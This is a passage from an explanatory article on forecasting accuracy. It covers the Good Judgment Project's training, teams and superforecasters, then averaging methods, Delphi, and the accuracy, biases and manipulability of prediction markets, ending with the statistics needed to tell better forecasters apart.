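| 1 | 119 | 152 | 10% | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) |
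| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.20) |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |
| 4 | 102 | 131 | 7% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) |

The benefit was modest, but it lasted for months after less than an hour of teaching. The questions were new each year, but many people took part in more than one year, so the four years are not separate replications.

Chang and colleagues left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, which could distort the comparison. In the first year, the groups started with about 177 people each, but more of the trained people fell below the threshold. If those people were less committed, leaving them out would make the training look more effective than it was. However, the 2014 analysis by Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone and also found a benefit.

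Nobody knows which part of the course improved people's forecasts. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used for each forecast. Those who ticked comparison classes tended to do better, while the political principles as a group made no clear difference. This is weak evidence, since people may use comparison classes mainly on questions where good ones exist. Forecasts with the post-mortem box ticked scored worst, probably because people hold post-mortems after getting something wrong.

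### One question from start to finish

On 1 September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. A confrontation counted only if at least one civilian died. The best forecasters began with an estimate of roughly 20%, the share of past four-month periods in which such an event had happened.

A forecaster then adjusts for what is different this time. Suppose she reads about unusually tense disputes over fishing, and judges that such reports are 1.5 times as likely before a deadly clash as in a quiet period. Her starting probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 4, or a probability of about 27%.

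If nothing happens, she should lower her forecast as the deadline approaches, because there is less time left for a clash. With half the period gone, 27% falls to about 15%:

1 − (1 − 0.27)^(1/2) = 0.15

By 11 December, with three weeks left, it would be about 5%. That day, a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, which settled the question as a yes.

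Her average daily Brier score would have been about 0.70, far worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every day. The project's trained teams scored 0.72, and its untrained individuals did slightly better with 0.66, probably because they had not lowered their forecasts as far. The trained teams had still followed a sensible method, and one bad score is only weak evidence against it.

### Working in teams

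Teams helped more than training did. The next table shows average Brier scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

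Among untrained people, teamwork lowered the score by 17% in the first week of a question and by 38% in the last. The effect therefore varied a lot, which Tetlock's figure of roughly 10% doesn't show. Teams probably gained most near the end because there was more news to share by then.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports the effects of teamwork and training as correlations with accuracy among 743 people who took part in both years. The correlation was 0.30 for teamwork (95% range about 0.23 to 0.36) and 0.17 for training (about 0.10 to 0.24). These ranges treat every forecaster as independent, but teammates read each other's arguments and made some of the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty about teamwork is larger.

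People who worked alone did better if they could see others' forecasts, but people who discussed their forecasts in teams did better still. Team members had also received training in how to criticise each other constructively, so the experiment can't show how well teams would do without that training.

Tetlock thinks the teams were in little danger of groupthink, where members agree too quickly to avoid conflict, because they met online and had no leader. Many psychologists had expected groupthink, and some teams did have taboos. For one question, forecasters had to estimate the probability that Swiss or French investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people thought the question was really whether Israel had killed him, and were too offended to discuss it. The best forecasters listed several ways that polonium could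 have got into the body and gave a higher probability, and investigators did find it.

*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) analysed what team members wrote to each other. Teams that cooperated more were more accurate, as were teams that discussed probabilities more explicitly. However, cooperation was not randomly assigned, so better forecasters may have been more willing to cooperate.

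### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project took the five best forecasters from each of its 12 experimental groups. It called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. They were roughly the top 2%, and the project chose new superforecasters the same way after each later year.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that labelling the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" does not mean that 2% of people are superforecasters. Any group has a top 2%, and nothing in the data suggested a natural gap between them and the rest, so the label marks a cut-off.

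Some of the top 2% must have been lucky in the first year. If accuracy were all luck, they would start about 2.4 standard deviations better than average and be average the next year. If luck and skill mattered equally, they would keep half their lead. Statisticians call this decline regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues saw no sign of it in the second year, when the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin.

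Luck could still have played a part. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. By luck alone, only about 2% would have finished in the top 2% again. But the other 30% or so lost their status, so some individuals did regress toward the mean.

The average may have held up because the superforecasters' circumstances improved at the same time. They had excellent teammates and a flattering title, and they worked much harder. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61. They also shared more news and asked each other more questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic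 Predictions* (2015) attributes their accuracy to ability, skill at the task, motivation and surroundings.

The project did not randomly assign half of its top performers to stay where they were, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from grouping them. A month before questions were settled, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ordinary trained teams. This difference of about 43% combines the effects of selection, grouping, the superforecaster title and extra effort, with no separate margin of error for any of them.

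One partial remedy is to compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it, since they should be almost equally skilled. Horowitz and colleagues used this method, called regression discontinuity, and concluded that teamwork itself improved accuracy.

Skill also seems to last among people who never joined the elite teams. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average person had answered only 15. Over the remaining questions, which took most of two years, the groups differed in accuracy by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The experiment itself may have caused part of this gap, because people in trained teams had an advantage in both years.

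### Traits and habits

The tests that volunteers took at the start predicted their accuracy only weakly. Mellers and colleagues report the following correlations, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finding the missing piece in abstract patterns (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Resisting an obvious but wrong answer (Cognitive Reflection Test) | 0.15 |
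| Knowledge of current politics, both tests combined | 0.22 |
| Willingness to consider evidence against one's own views | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. The true relationship in the general population may be stronger, because these volunteers were unusually able. They scored about as well as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and it is hard to tell people apart with a test when nearly all of them get high scores.

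Tetlock's foxes had forecast better than his hedgehogs, but the distinction did not predict accuracy in the new study. That study only asked people to place themselves on a scale between the two, and most people may not know which they are. The result for open-mindedness is not robust either. In the four years that Chang and colleagues studied, neither open-mindedness nor perseverance reliably predicted accuracy, while measures of reasoning and numeracy mostly did.

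During the tournament, people who spent longer on a question before answering and those who revised their forecasts more often also tended to be more accurate. Chang and colleagues found that veterans of earlier years did no better than newcomers with the same training, but people who made more forecasts per question did better. These links may not be causal, since someone who cares enough to revise a forecast probably does other useful things too.

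Intelligence seemed to matter less over time. The correlation between pattern test scores and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice may have partly made up for differences in ability.

Using all these measures together, Chang and colleagues could explain only 10% to 20% of the variation in any year, even after adding training and the number of revisions.

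### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can improve by being less biased, by knowing more, or by being less erratic. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate how much each contributed.

They explain information, bias and noise with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and people forecast the chance of two heads. Without further knowledge, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts go up and down with the true chances, and this useful variation is information. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%. His forecasts are too high on average, which is bias. A third person sees a toss of another coin and mistakes it for the first toss. She will also say 50% or 0%, but this variation has nothing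 to do with the outcome, so it is noise.

For real events, the model adds up all the signals for and against an event into one number, Z, which has a variance of 1. The event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster's own reading of the signals is another number, F, and the three parts are:

bias = average of F − average of Z

information = covariance of F and Z

noise = variance of F − covariance of F and Z

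The covariance measures how closely F and Z move together. A perfect forecaster would have an information score of 1, with no bias or noise.

Nobody can observe Z or F. Satopää and colleagues assume that both follow bell curves and that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, which they would otherwise correct. They can then estimate the three parts from a long series of probabilities and outcomes. They used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, worded so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. These are their estimates for 140 questions, 30 days before each was settled, with 95% ranges in brackets.

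| | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 (0.14 to 0.60) | 0.32 (0.22 to 0.41) | 1.02 (0.78 to 1.32) | 0.19 |
| Trained teams | 0.22 (0.00 to 0.45) | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | 0.65 (0.46 to 0.91) | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 (−0.30 to 0.12) | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.67) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.08 |

Ordinary forecasters' positive bias means that they overestimated the chance of change. The model estimates that change occurred about 20% of the time, and someone who always forecast 20% would have scored about 0.16. Untrained individuals did worse than this simple baseline, trained teams did slightly better, and superforecasters had half as much error. Nobody could have known the exact frequency in advance, but anyone who assumed that change is uncommon would have come close.

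Satopää and colleagues divided up an improvement by changing one part at a time from its value in the weaker group to its value in the stronger one. The result depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged the results over all six orders.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total reduction in expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
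| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 33.3% |

Less noise accounts for nearly all of the benefit of training and for about half of the other two differences. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to reduce bias and had described superforecasters as unusually good at spotting subtle clues. The result suggests that much of the superforecasters' advantage comes from discipline, such as giving similar answers to similar questions.

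But the finding that training reduced noise and barely reduced bias depends partly on how the model defines the two terms. In the model, bias means only a tendency to put probabilities too high or too low across the board. Overconfidence counts as noise, because random errors make forecasts too extreme. Most psychologists would call overconfidence a bias, and the training had warned against it.

Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term may also include anything the model fails to describe, although the method worked well on simulated data. Superforecasters were bound to have little noise because the project had picked them for their good scores, so their low figure doesn't show that people could become accurate forecasters by being more consistent.

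The model also showed that superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams in the last ten days before a question was settled, because they pushed their probabilities too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were gambling on extreme forecasts to finish first. If an event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.5% instead of 5% scores slightly better when the event doesn't happen, but brings a large penalty about one time in twenty, when it does.

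### Did they beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The project's best-known result is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30%. This claim came from David Ignatius, a *Washington Post* columnist, who wrote in 2013 that the project had done better than a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. Tetlock said in 2015 that Ignatius had relied on classified sources, and that he could discuss the result only because Ignatius had published it. Tetlock gave the margin as 25% or 30%. Other journalists soon repeated the claim. *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project* (Campbell, 2015) quotes a National Public Radio story from April 2014 that credited it to "one report".

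The comparison was between two ways of combining forecasts as well as two groups of people. The analysts traded with each other, and the market price served as their joint forecast. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, the project took recent forecasts from selected participants, gave more weight to those with better records, more expertise and better test results, and then moved the weighted average closer to 0% or 100%. This kind of processing had greatly improved the project's results, so the 30% can't be a measure of how much better the people were.

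A fairer test would compare one market with another. A rough comparison is possible because the project also ran a prediction market for its volunteers. Tetlock said that superforecasters beat the volunteers' market by about the same margin as the project beat the analysts' market. If the analysts' market had an error of 100, the project's best forecasts would have had an error of 70 to 75. If the superforecasters were about that accurate, the volunteers' market must have had an error of about 100, like the analysts' market.

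On this estimate, the volunteers and the analysts were about equally accurate when both used markets. The figures are rounded and come from a talk, so either group could in fact have been several percent more accurate. The result is still remarkable, because the volunteers had no secret information and most were not professionals. But it gives no reason to think that an individual superforecaster would beat an individual analyst by 30%, and nobody has shown how well the analysts would have done with the same training, teams and formulas.

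### Evidence from outside the project

IARPA chose the questions and judged all the teams by the same measure, so the project's win did not depend on its own grading. The evidence for the separate effects of training, teams and grouping relies much more on the project's own work. Tetlock and Mellers co-wrote all the studies described above, both the experiments and the later analyses, including those by Chang, Horowitz and Satopää. The forecasts are public, so other researchers can check the calculations. Mark Steyvers, whose research for a rival team proposed a different way of scoring, used such data to compare forecasters at different lengths of time before the outcome. According to Tetlock, Steyvers found that superforecasters did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary participants did 80 days ahead. This confirms that the gap was large, but it is not a new experiment.

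Training has the most support from other researchers. Chang and colleagues cite several experiments, going back to 1980, in which feedback improved people's calibration or discrimination, and others in which university statistics courses improved their reasoning. Most of this work used students, single sessions or very short lessons. It supports the idea that people can learn to handle probabilities, but it doesn't show that an hour's course improves political forecasts for a year.

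The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment ran its own three-year tournament and also named its 60 best participants superforecasters, but it chose them by their results over the whole tournament. Their high scores over that period are therefore not independent evidence of skill, because lucky participants were more likely to be chosen. The American project avoided this problem by choosing people in one year and testing them on new questions in the next.

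An organisation that wants good forecasters may not be able to wait a year to score their forecasts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) discusses how measures of skill could help it decide whose forecasts to weight more heavily or whom to put in a small elite group. Ability tests give results within hours, and accurate forecasters tend to be good at other logical and numerical tasks. But the correlation is about 0.22, so someone who scores one standard deviation above average on such a test can be expected to forecast only 0.22 standard deviations better than average. A test can narrow a large pool of applicants, but the organisation still has to score their forecasts to find the best forecasters.

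## Are combined forecasts and betting markets more accurate than individuals?

Tetlock attributes much of the Good Judgment Project's victory to its formulas for combining forecasts. An organisation can average its forecasters' predictions before it knows which forecasters are good, and simple algebra shows why it usually should.

### Why averaging works

Suppose two people give an event chances of 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. But the average of their forecasts is 70%, which has a squared error of only 0.09. The difference of 0.01 is the spread of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from 70%. The same relation holds for any number of forecasters and either outcome:

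squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

In the proof, each person's error is her forecast minus the group's average, plus that average minus the outcome. The differences from the group's average add up to zero, so after the errors are squared and averaged, only the two squared parts remain.

The group's average forecast can therefore never have a worse Brier score than the average of its members' scores. It can score worse than the best member, as it did here, but following the best member requires knowing in advance who that will be.

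Averaging gains nothing when everyone gives the same number, and little when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose each person typically misses the best possible forecast by 20 percentage points, for an average squared miss of 0.04. If people err high as often as low, and any two people's misses have a correlation of r, the average of n people has an expected squared miss of:

0.04 × (r + (1 − r)/n)

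If one person's forecast has an error variance of 0.04, averaging the forecasts of a hundred people reduces it to 0.0004 when their errors are unrelated. When the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging ten people reduces it to 0.022 and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.0202, so the last 90 people add almost nothing.

Zellner and colleagues report that shared sources and similar education are among the biggest difficulties in combining judgements. They also describe competition as a remedy. People who compete to be the most accurate have a reason to exaggerate what only they know, which makes their forecasts less honest but also less alike. Theorists have shown that the average forecast can become more accurate as a result.

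### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The pandemic provided a large test of averaging forecasts. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from more than 90 research groups and combined them every week. It first used the mean of the models' forecasts, then switched that summer to the median, which is less affected by a few extreme forecasts. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared the combined forecasts of deaths with those of 27 of the individual models, nationally and by state, up to October 2021.

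The combined forecast was more consistently accurate than any single model. About a third of the models failed to beat a baseline that predicted no change. Individual models' accuracy also varied greatly between places and periods, so an official who chose one for its recent record could easily have ended up with poor forecasts.

Combining forecasts does little to correct errors that most of the models share, as the hub's forecasts of new cases showed. Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that combined forecasts again did better than other approaches, but that forecasts generally did worst when cases were changing quickly. During the growth phases of the big waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them.

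### Delphi

RAND's Delphi method adds written discussion to averaging. The experts answer anonymously, and between rounds they often see each other's reasons as well as the estimates. Anonymity is meant to stop a senior or talkative member from swaying the rest, and to let people change their minds without embarrassment.

Convergence alone does not improve the group's forecast. If two people who said 60% and 80% both move to 70%, their average error falls from 0.10 to 0.09, but the spread falls to zero and the group's forecast is still 70%. The group's forecast improves only if those further from the truth move more than the others.

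Some evidence suggests that the Delphi method improves accuracy. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of estimates from people who had no contact, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. These results partly answer Sackman's complaint that nobody had validated the method. But many of the experiments used students and almanac questions, and the counts don't show how large the gains were.

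### Moving the average away from 50%

An average can also be too cautious. Imagine two people who would both start at 50% on some question. Each then finds a different piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces of evidence, and knew them to be independent, would multiply the odds:

(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, or about 84%

The average is still 70%, because neither person knows what the other has found. Forecasters correct for this by raising the odds of the average to a power greater than 1, which moves it closer to 0% or 100%. In this example the right power is 2.

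The adjustment makes the forecast worse if the two people have read the same article. The best forecast is then still 70%, and saying 84% raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23. The adjustment also makes forecasts worse if people are already overconfident.

A less obvious problem is that squaring the odds of the average forecast assumes a starting point of 50%. Suppose the event has a base rate of 10%, and two people with separate evidence have each raised their forecast to 30%. Each person's evidence has multiplied the odds by almost four, so the combined evidence justifies a forecast of about 62%. Squaring the odds of the average would instead lower the forecast from 30% to about 16%.

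The power must therefore be estimated from past questions of a similar type, answered by similar people, and then tested on new ones. Teams' forecasts should need a smaller adjustment than those of people working alone, because team members have already shared much of their evidence.

### Markets against polls of forecasters

A prediction market combines forecasts without a formula. People buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Many economists therefore expected markets to beat any poll.

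*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared betting markets with combined forecasts in the Good Judgment Project. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in markets or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, for 261 events over two years. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But once the researchers weighted and adjusted the probabilities, the teams' combined forecasts were more accurate than the market prices. The teams' advantage was largest in the early stages of long-running questions.

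The superforecasters did not contribute to this win. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the teams had up to 15 members, and the formula used each person's earlier record. An organisation without such records could not copy the method immediately, and this evidence suggests it might do better with a market than with a simple average.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people use both methods, which removed the difference between the groups. Traders had to state their own probability before each trade. Combining these probabilities with the market price gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the price alone, so the trades had not fully conveyed what the traders knew. Both experiments come from the project that developed the polling method, and they used small markets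 in which nobody could win much.

### From a price to a probability

A betting market might sell a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, while someone who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 10 cents by taking the other side for 40 cents. When buyers and sellers balance, people read the 60-cent price as a 60% probability.

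The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that this price need not be the average belief. Suppose traders with $60 between them put the chance at 62%, traders with $40 put it at 20%, and everyone bets everything. At a price of 60 cents, the first group buys 100 contracts, and the second group spends 40 cents each on 100 contracts that pay if the event doesn't happen, so the market balances. The average belief, weighted by money, is about 45%. If traders bet more cautiously, the price can equal this average exactly. Fees and delayed payouts also affect the price. For example, few people will pay 99 cents today for a dollar in two years.

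Gamblers have long paid too much for bets on unlikely outcomes, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million trades on Polymarket, a large exchange that uses cryptocurrency. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents for a contract lost an average of 19.3 cents per dollar spent. At that rate, a contract priced at 5 cents would pay out about 4% of the time. Buyers who paid 90 cents or more gained an average of 0.83 cents per dollar.

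But the 95% range for the larger figure includes zero, and the result depends on the weighting. Polymarket often lists many contracts under one heading, such as one for each candidate in an election. Long shots lost 6.3% when every contract was weighted equally, but gained 4.1% when every heading was. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency, and absent in sports. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also reports that calibration on Polymarket and its American rival Kalshi differs by subject, time remaining and size of trade. Applying the same correction to all low prices would therefore make some of them less accurate.

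### Thin trading and manipulation

A price means less when few people trade. On Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money, an automated trader holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares and sets the price of "yes" at:

number of "no" shares / total number of shares

After each purchase, it keeps the product of the two stocks constant. If it starts with 100 shares of each, the price is 50%. A customer who spends 10 units receives about 19 "yes" shares and raises the price to almost 55%. If it starts with 1,000 shares of each, the same purchase raises the price only to 50.5%.

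Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 Manifold markets to test how long a deliberate price change lasts. They randomly raised the price in each market by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and where another site offered a probability for the same event. A follow-up using a currency that people could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Five points may have been small enough to look plausible, so traders might have reacted more strongly to a bigger change.

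Many political betting markets have few traders. ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* found that 80% of Polymarket's markets on congressional races had fewer than 100 accounts trading, and only ten markets had reached 1,000.

But a large trade isn't always manipulation. In 2024 one trader using several accounts bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump, and some commentators suspected an attempt to create momentum. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) points out that he made almost $50 million and had moved the price towards the correct outcome. While a trader is buying, observers can't tell whether he is deliberately losing money to move the price or knows more than the market.

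### Disputes over wording

Traders bet on how someone will apply a market's written rules, and the result can differ from what most people would say happened. In 2025 a Polymarket contract on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July drew well over $100 million in trading. In June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. Holders of a separate cryptocurrency, who may have bets of their own, vote on disputed Polymarket questions, and they settled this one as "no".

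By the end, the price was a forecast of the vote. Tournaments have the same weakness. For example, a stabbing settled the South China Sea question. But tournament participants lose only points, and the organisers have no stake in the answer.

### The 2024 election

Throughout the autumn of 2024, prediction markets gave Trump a better chance of winning than the leading poll-based models did. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared the daily Brier scores of the markets and the models over the last month of the campaign, using trading data that Kalshi supplied.

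| | National race | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (polls) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (polls) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist (polls) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

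The markets' lead looks decisive in the first two columns, but these contain little independent evidence. The national figures are 30 daily scores for one event. Anyone who said 60% every day would have scored 0.16, and anyone who said 50% would have scored 0.25. Trump also won all seven battleground states, so anyone who leaned further towards him nationally was likely to do better in each of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* works out what such a result is worth. Someone who was 90% sure that 50% was the right forecast, and 60% the wrong one, should still be 88% sure after Trump's victory:

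(9/1) × (0.5/0.6) = 7.5 to 1, or 88%

The Senate races were more varied, and Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight forecast them almost equally well. FiveThirtyEight did much better in the House districts. Kalshi had opened its House contracts only six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, compared with $168 million for its two main presidential contracts. Crane and Strumpf attribute Kalshi's weaker House results to the thin trading, but acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck.

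Their data are more convincing evidence against another criticism, commentators' claim that the markets leaned towards Trump because young men dominated them. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30, but people who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, stayed closer to the poll-based models, as one would expect if well-funded traders were correcting the price elsewhere.

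Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, reached a much less favourable verdict after studying more than 2,500 markets in the last five weeks of the same campaign. They report that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's, which reverses Crane and Strumpf's ranking. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) concludes from these figures that the most quoted exchange was the least accurate. But the exchanges listed different contracts, and a percentage of correct predictions depends heavily on how many were easy, as Finley's did. Crane and Strumpf compared forecasters on the same contests, so their ranking is more trustworthy for those contests.

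Clinton and Huang's evidence on inefficiency is harder to dismiss. Identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and the opportunities to profit from this peaked in the last two weeks. If "yes" costs 55 cents on one exchange and "no" costs 40 cents on another, a trader who buys both pays 95 cents for a guaranteed dollar, before fees. Daily price changes also tended to reverse part of the previous day's change or had little connection with it. In an efficient market, traders could not predict such reversals.

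In *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Saiegh found that forecasts derived from the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index did better than both polls and prediction markets. He also found that prediction markets tended to put Trump's chances too high, though the election result can't show this, because Trump won.

### Larger markets in 2025 and 2026

Trading on American elections reached $2.7 billion for the 2026 midterms, compared with $8.5 billion for 2024 and $0.9 billion for 2025, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). These totals count contracts at face value, so a contract bought for 5 cents counts as $1.

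Kalshi and Polymarket both announced that their favourites had won 98% of the midterm races. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) explains that easy races inflated this figure. About 270 members of the House won by more than 15 percentage points, and the exchanges counted such races in their totals. A Reason Foundation analysis found that Kalshi's favourites won 99% of the 344 races without public polls, but 89% of the 210 races with them. Pollsters mostly work where the result is in doubt, so the 89% is a better measure of skill.

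The fairest comparison is between markets and models that had access to the same polls. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* analysis which found that markets were no better than election forecasts for most of the midterm campaign. Markets became more accurate than the forecasts near Election Day, when the forecasts and polls were out of date. Their advantage may therefore come mainly from how quickly traders react to news, which is useful in the last week but less useful to someone planning months ahead.

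They also had some conspicuous failures. In August, a candidate named Hong lost a primary in Wisconsin after traders had given her about a 95% chance of winning. Fortune (2026) reports that Polymarket deleted a post putting her chance at 96%, while Kalshi's founders replied that 5% is not 0%. They are right, and testing such prices requires counting how often candidates priced that high lose. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Turns Election Markets Into New Midterm Forecasting Hub* reports that Kalshi cited a *Washington Post* analysis of hundreds of 2026 primaries, in which candidates priced between 70% and 80% won 75% of the time. Prices in that range were well calibrated, but the result doesn't test prices of 95%.

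Supporters of prediction markets had argued for decades that accuracy would improve once more people traded (Asterisk, 2026). But much of the new money has gone to sports, which made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Sports betting doesn't make prices more accurate in thinly traded markets, such as those on individual House races.

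Markets on economic data attract enough trading to be compared with professional forecasters. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compares Kalshi's prices with surveys and with forecasts derived from financial markets. It describes Kalshi's prices as a valuable benchmark because they update continuously and give probabilities for a whole range of outcomes. Katz, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that Kalshi's forecasts were "on par" with the professionals'. He added that where Kalshi was more accurate, much of its advantage came from a single Federal Reserve meeting in September 2024.

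## How many forecasts does it take to show that one forecaster is better?

Kalshi's lead comes mostly from one Federal Reserve meeting, so it might not last through another year of meetings. Most track records have the same weakness, because luck usually affects the score on any one question far more than skill does.

### The calculation

Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%. One forecaster says 50% and always scores 0.25. Another says 60% and scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.26. The second forecaster is worse by 0.01 on average, but on any one question she either beats the first by 0.09 or loses by 0.11. The standard deviation of the gap between their scores is 0.1, ten times the average gap.

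Over n independent questions, the standard deviation of the average difference shrinks to 0.1/√n. After 100 questions it is 0.01, and MacKay calculates in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) that the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead. After 400 questions, that chance falls to 2%.

Researchers usually ask for more than a lead. They accept a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which would happen 5% of the time if the two were equally good. They also want an 80% chance of passing this test when the difference exists, which statisticians call 80% power. For that, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold:

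n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 784

Detecting a difference of 0.01 between two forecasters' scores takes 784 questions. The first superforecasters answered 95 questions in a year, so two of them would need more than eight years to answer that many. With 100 questions, a researcher would detect the difference only 17% of the time. Doubling the difference cuts the number of questions needed to a quarter, so a difference of 0.02 takes 196 questions, while one of 0.005 takes 3,136.

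Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, but MacKay shows that the standard deviation can't exceed the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two people's forecasts. If that gap is ten percentage points, the standard deviation is at most 0.1.

MacKay won his mathematics department's contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. He estimated that a convincing lead would have been about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky. The number of questions limits professional research too. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used all 202 questions from a tournament to test whether language models forecast better after deliberating. With that many questions, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of a standard deviation.

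### When questions share their luck

The calculation assumes that each question provides separate evidence. State results in a US presidential election don't, because one polling error or late swing can affect many states at once. Suppose two forecasters' score differences have a standard deviation of s in each state and a correlation of r between any two states. Over T elections with N states each, the variance of the average difference is:

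s² × (r + (1 − r)/N) / T

The part in brackets also limited the benefit of averaging people who make the same mistakes. If the 50 states were independent, 16 elections would provide the 784 results needed. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 50 states count as fewer than five independent ones, so it would take 170 elections, or 680 years. Adding thousands of counties would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number of places, the forecasters would need 157 elections.

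### The presidential forecasts

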